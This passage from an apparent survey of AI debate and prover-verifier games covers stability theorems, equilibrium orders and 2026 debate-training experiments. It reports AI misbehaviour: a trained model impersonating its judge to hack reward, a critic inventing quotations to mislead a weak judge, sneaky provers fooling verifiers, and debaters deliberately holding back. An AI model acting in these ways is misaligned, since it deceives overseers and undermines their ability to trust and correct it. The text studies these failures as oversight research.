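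- On nearly all questions, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim in a sufficiently stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, some estimator holds its average payoff to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η can be as small as the estimator's computing power allows.

A prover that maximizes its payoff against the best estimator must therefore answer almost all questions correctly. Such a prover and estimator form an equilibrium in which the prover commits first and the estimator responds. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the prover can still be wrong on some.

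The rewards are small. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of about 0.0039. A prover that is right 90% of the time gets at most 0.0035 plus η, so η must be below 0.0004 to guarantee that the honest prover earns more. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is more than six million here. It also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so the debaters can use only a few in each.

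The second part of the theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists but doesn't show how to train one. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns all answers equal probability, and corrects it whenever the prover could distinguish its probabilities from the truth. A bound on regret limits the number of corrections, which keeps the estimator reasonably small. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle.

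### Arguments that depend on every detail

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies say so, and two thirds of them do. Reversing a quarter of the favorable studies would remove the majority. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being reversed and the conclusion changes every time, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favorable, reversing any one favorable study changes the conclusion, and ρ is 50. In a proof with 99 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 99.

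An honest prover whose only argument is unstable can lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. Only the first part of the theorem requires stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematics and save this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

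The paper's original 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the second debater can object that an argument is too sensitive, and a correct objection defeats the argument. If the debater doesn't object, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If a liar claims that two thirds of the studies are favorable when at most half are, at least a quarter of the studies it calls favorable are not, so a random choice among them exposes a lie at least 25% of the time.

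With three levels like this, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a liar, and 300 debates have a more than 99% chance. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking everything would require checking almost a million claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgment is the answers people give.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are much easier to train than a response that depends on the prover's commitment.

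### Prover-verifier games

Debate usually leaves the judge unchanged. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also trains the judge, called the verifier. The verifier is trained to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, while a more powerful prover always argues for "yes". Their objectives agree when "yes" is correct and conflict when it isn't, so the game is not zero-sum. The goal is a verifier that a prover can convince whenever the correct answer is "yes", but that no prover can trick when it is "no".

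Whether training leads there depends on which player commits first, as a small example shows. The prover sees a number x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can send the verifier either a proof of x's true value or a blank message. The verifier sees only this message and then states a probability that x is 1. The verifier's loss is −ln of the probability it gives to the true value of x, and the prover's loss is −ln of the probability the verifier gives to 1. The verifier's probabilities are limited to between 1% and 99% to keep the losses finite.

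If the verifier goes first, it can commit to reporting a 99% probability that x is 1 after seeing a proof of it, and 1% after any other message. The prover's best response is to send the proof whenever x is 1. When x is 0, no message helps the prover. The verifier therefore assigns 99% to the right answer in both cases.

If the prover goes first, it compares these two commitments:

| Prover's commitment | Verifier's response | Prover's average loss | Verifier's average loss |
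|---|---|---|---|
| Send a proof whenever x is 1 | 99% after a proof, otherwise 1% | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| Always send a blank message | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The prover does better by hiding everything, so the verifier learns nothing. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to blank messages when the prover goes first. When both players learn at the same time, gradient descent leads to useful proofs, provided that every message initially has some chance of being sent.

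They then compare all eight orders in which the players can choose their strategies and learn the question.

| Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Verifier chooses before the prover and before the question is known (two versions) | Always a working proof system |
| Both choose together, then learn the question | A working proof system, but also a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover chooses, then the verifier, then both learn the question | The prover hides information |
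| Verifier knows the question before choosing (four versions) | The verifier can choose the right answer to that one question and needs no proof |

In prover-estimator debate, the prover can safely go first because the rules already commit the judge, and the estimator that responds to the prover is another debater.

In practice, Anil and colleagues trained both players together, because working out how a leader should allow for the follower's response takes a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further. This is the usual exploiter test, and it can miss false proofs that are hard to find. In one task, the verifier had to identify the color of a small plus sign in an image but could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. Even against the strengthened prover, all of the verifier's "yes" answers were correct. A verifier that had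 trained with a fully cooperative prover could be fooled every time.

### Solutions that people can check

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends prover-verifier games into a general framework in which a trusted verifier with limited computing power learns to question one or more powerful provers that it can't trust. The framework includes earlier protocols and several new ones. Hammond and Adam-Day compare them in theory and test them on two tasks: deciding whether two networks of points have the same structure, and checking computer code with language models.

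Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models in a game where small verifiers learn to predict whether a solution is correct, "helpful" provers learn to write correct solutions that the verifiers accept, and "sneaky" provers learn to write wrong ones that fool them. During training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool. People with limited time, who had not taken part in training, also got better at checking the helpful provers' solutions. But they got worse at checking the sneaky provers' solutions, so the benefit of the training depends on which prover wrote the solution.

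In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves a problem and a "translator" turns the solution into a proof that is easy to check. The paper proves that, if the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solution and the verifier is reliable. The verifier learns from known answers, whereas debate is meant for tasks where nobody knows the answers.

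### Debate training in 2026

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. The best recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026).

In one experiment, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on hard math problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct without an answer key. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote a critique of each solution. The judge voted eight times. The model's reward as solver was the share of votes in the solution's favor, and its reward as critic was the remaining share.

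The baseline model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% for the baseline, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Preliminary versions with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests the critic has to keep learning along with the solver.

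The critic did not become honest, however. Even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so late in training, because its reward increased only when the solver lost votes. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge by default unless developers add such restrictions.

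A simple game with invented numbers shows how the solver can be honest and the critic dishonest at the same equilibrium. The table gives the solver's reward, and the critic gets 1 minus that amount.

| | Critic confirms correct solutions | Critic attacks every solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The solver earns more with a correct solution, whatever the critic does. The critic raises its own reward from 0.1 to 0.4 by attacking correct solutions. At equilibrium, the solver gives a correct solution, the critic misleads the judge, and neither is exploitable. If the critic's attacks were persuasive enough to reduce the solver's reward for a correct solution to 0.2, the same as for an incorrect one, the solver would have no incentive to be correct.

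In this experiment the solver and the critic are the same model, so the training that improves its math also rewards it for misleading a judge. A developer who only wants good solutions might accept a dishonest critic if it were a separate model.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The theorems about debate define human judgment as correct. With a real judge, low exploitability means only that no opponent can win many more votes from that judge. If the judge has a consistent bias, answers that fit the bias can win even at equilibrium. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that a liar can win a debate by being more convincing. It adds that most of the positive results come from experiments where the judge couldn't see the reference material.

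*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what a model learns over a series of debates. It shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause large errors in what the model learns, and that an adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge.

Experiments that don't train the models suggest when a critic helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five combinations of models and tasks in which the judge could see all the information. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of them and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds a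 difference between human and AI judges, which is a problem for training because people can't judge millions of debates.

Kenton and colleagues found that better debates can partly make up for a weaker judge. When the solver could reply to the critique, a weakened judge's results were close to those of the standard judge with a single critique. But training a critic to convince the judge of the truth was difficult, even with the correct answers available. The critic could learn to recognize wrong solutions, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge.

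Developers might also want more than honesty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information they should have kept private.

### Getting close to equilibrium

A guarantee about equilibrium is useful only if training gets close to an equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities were often close to 50%. The prover hardly changed during training and usually earned negative or near-zero reward. Its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim.

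Guan and Hou conclude that models can't necessarily learn honest equilibria. They also write that the agents settled on strategies that exploit the estimator, but the prover barely changed, so the evidence for this is weak. The models were small, the debates had few levels, and none of the tests included deliberately hidden errors. They say the results don't refute the theory, but their experiment does show that correct incentives aren't enough if the models can't yet write sensible subclaims or judge how likely they are.

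Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to the general worry by noting that developers can check the prover's average payoff. At equilibrium, a payoff above a known level means that the prover's answers are almost always right. This check works only if the estimator is close to a best response, because a dishonest prover can also get a high payoff against a weak estimator.

To check whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Neither side improved consistently after about 40% of training, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. This suggests that learning had leveled off, but a newly trained critic might still find weaknesses that the old one had missed.

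### Debaters that hold back

Even if every strategy that maximizes reward is honest, a model may not try to maximize its reward. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a debater that could find the flaw in an argument but deliberately doesn't, so that training won't change its behavior. The false argument then wins, and the theorem doesn't apply because the debater isn't playing a best response.

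Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy rose to about its usual peak. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors. They call the test mild because an instruction in a prompt may be much easier to override than a goal the model has already learned.

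UK AISI proposes freezing one player and training the other further. If the frozen player's reward doesn't fall much, this is evidence that the players weren't holding back. However, a model that keeps holding back during the test would produce the same result. The institute also suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best ones to estimate how well the debater should be able to do. This estimate doesn't depend on the debater's cooperation, but it gives only a lower limit on what the debater could have found.
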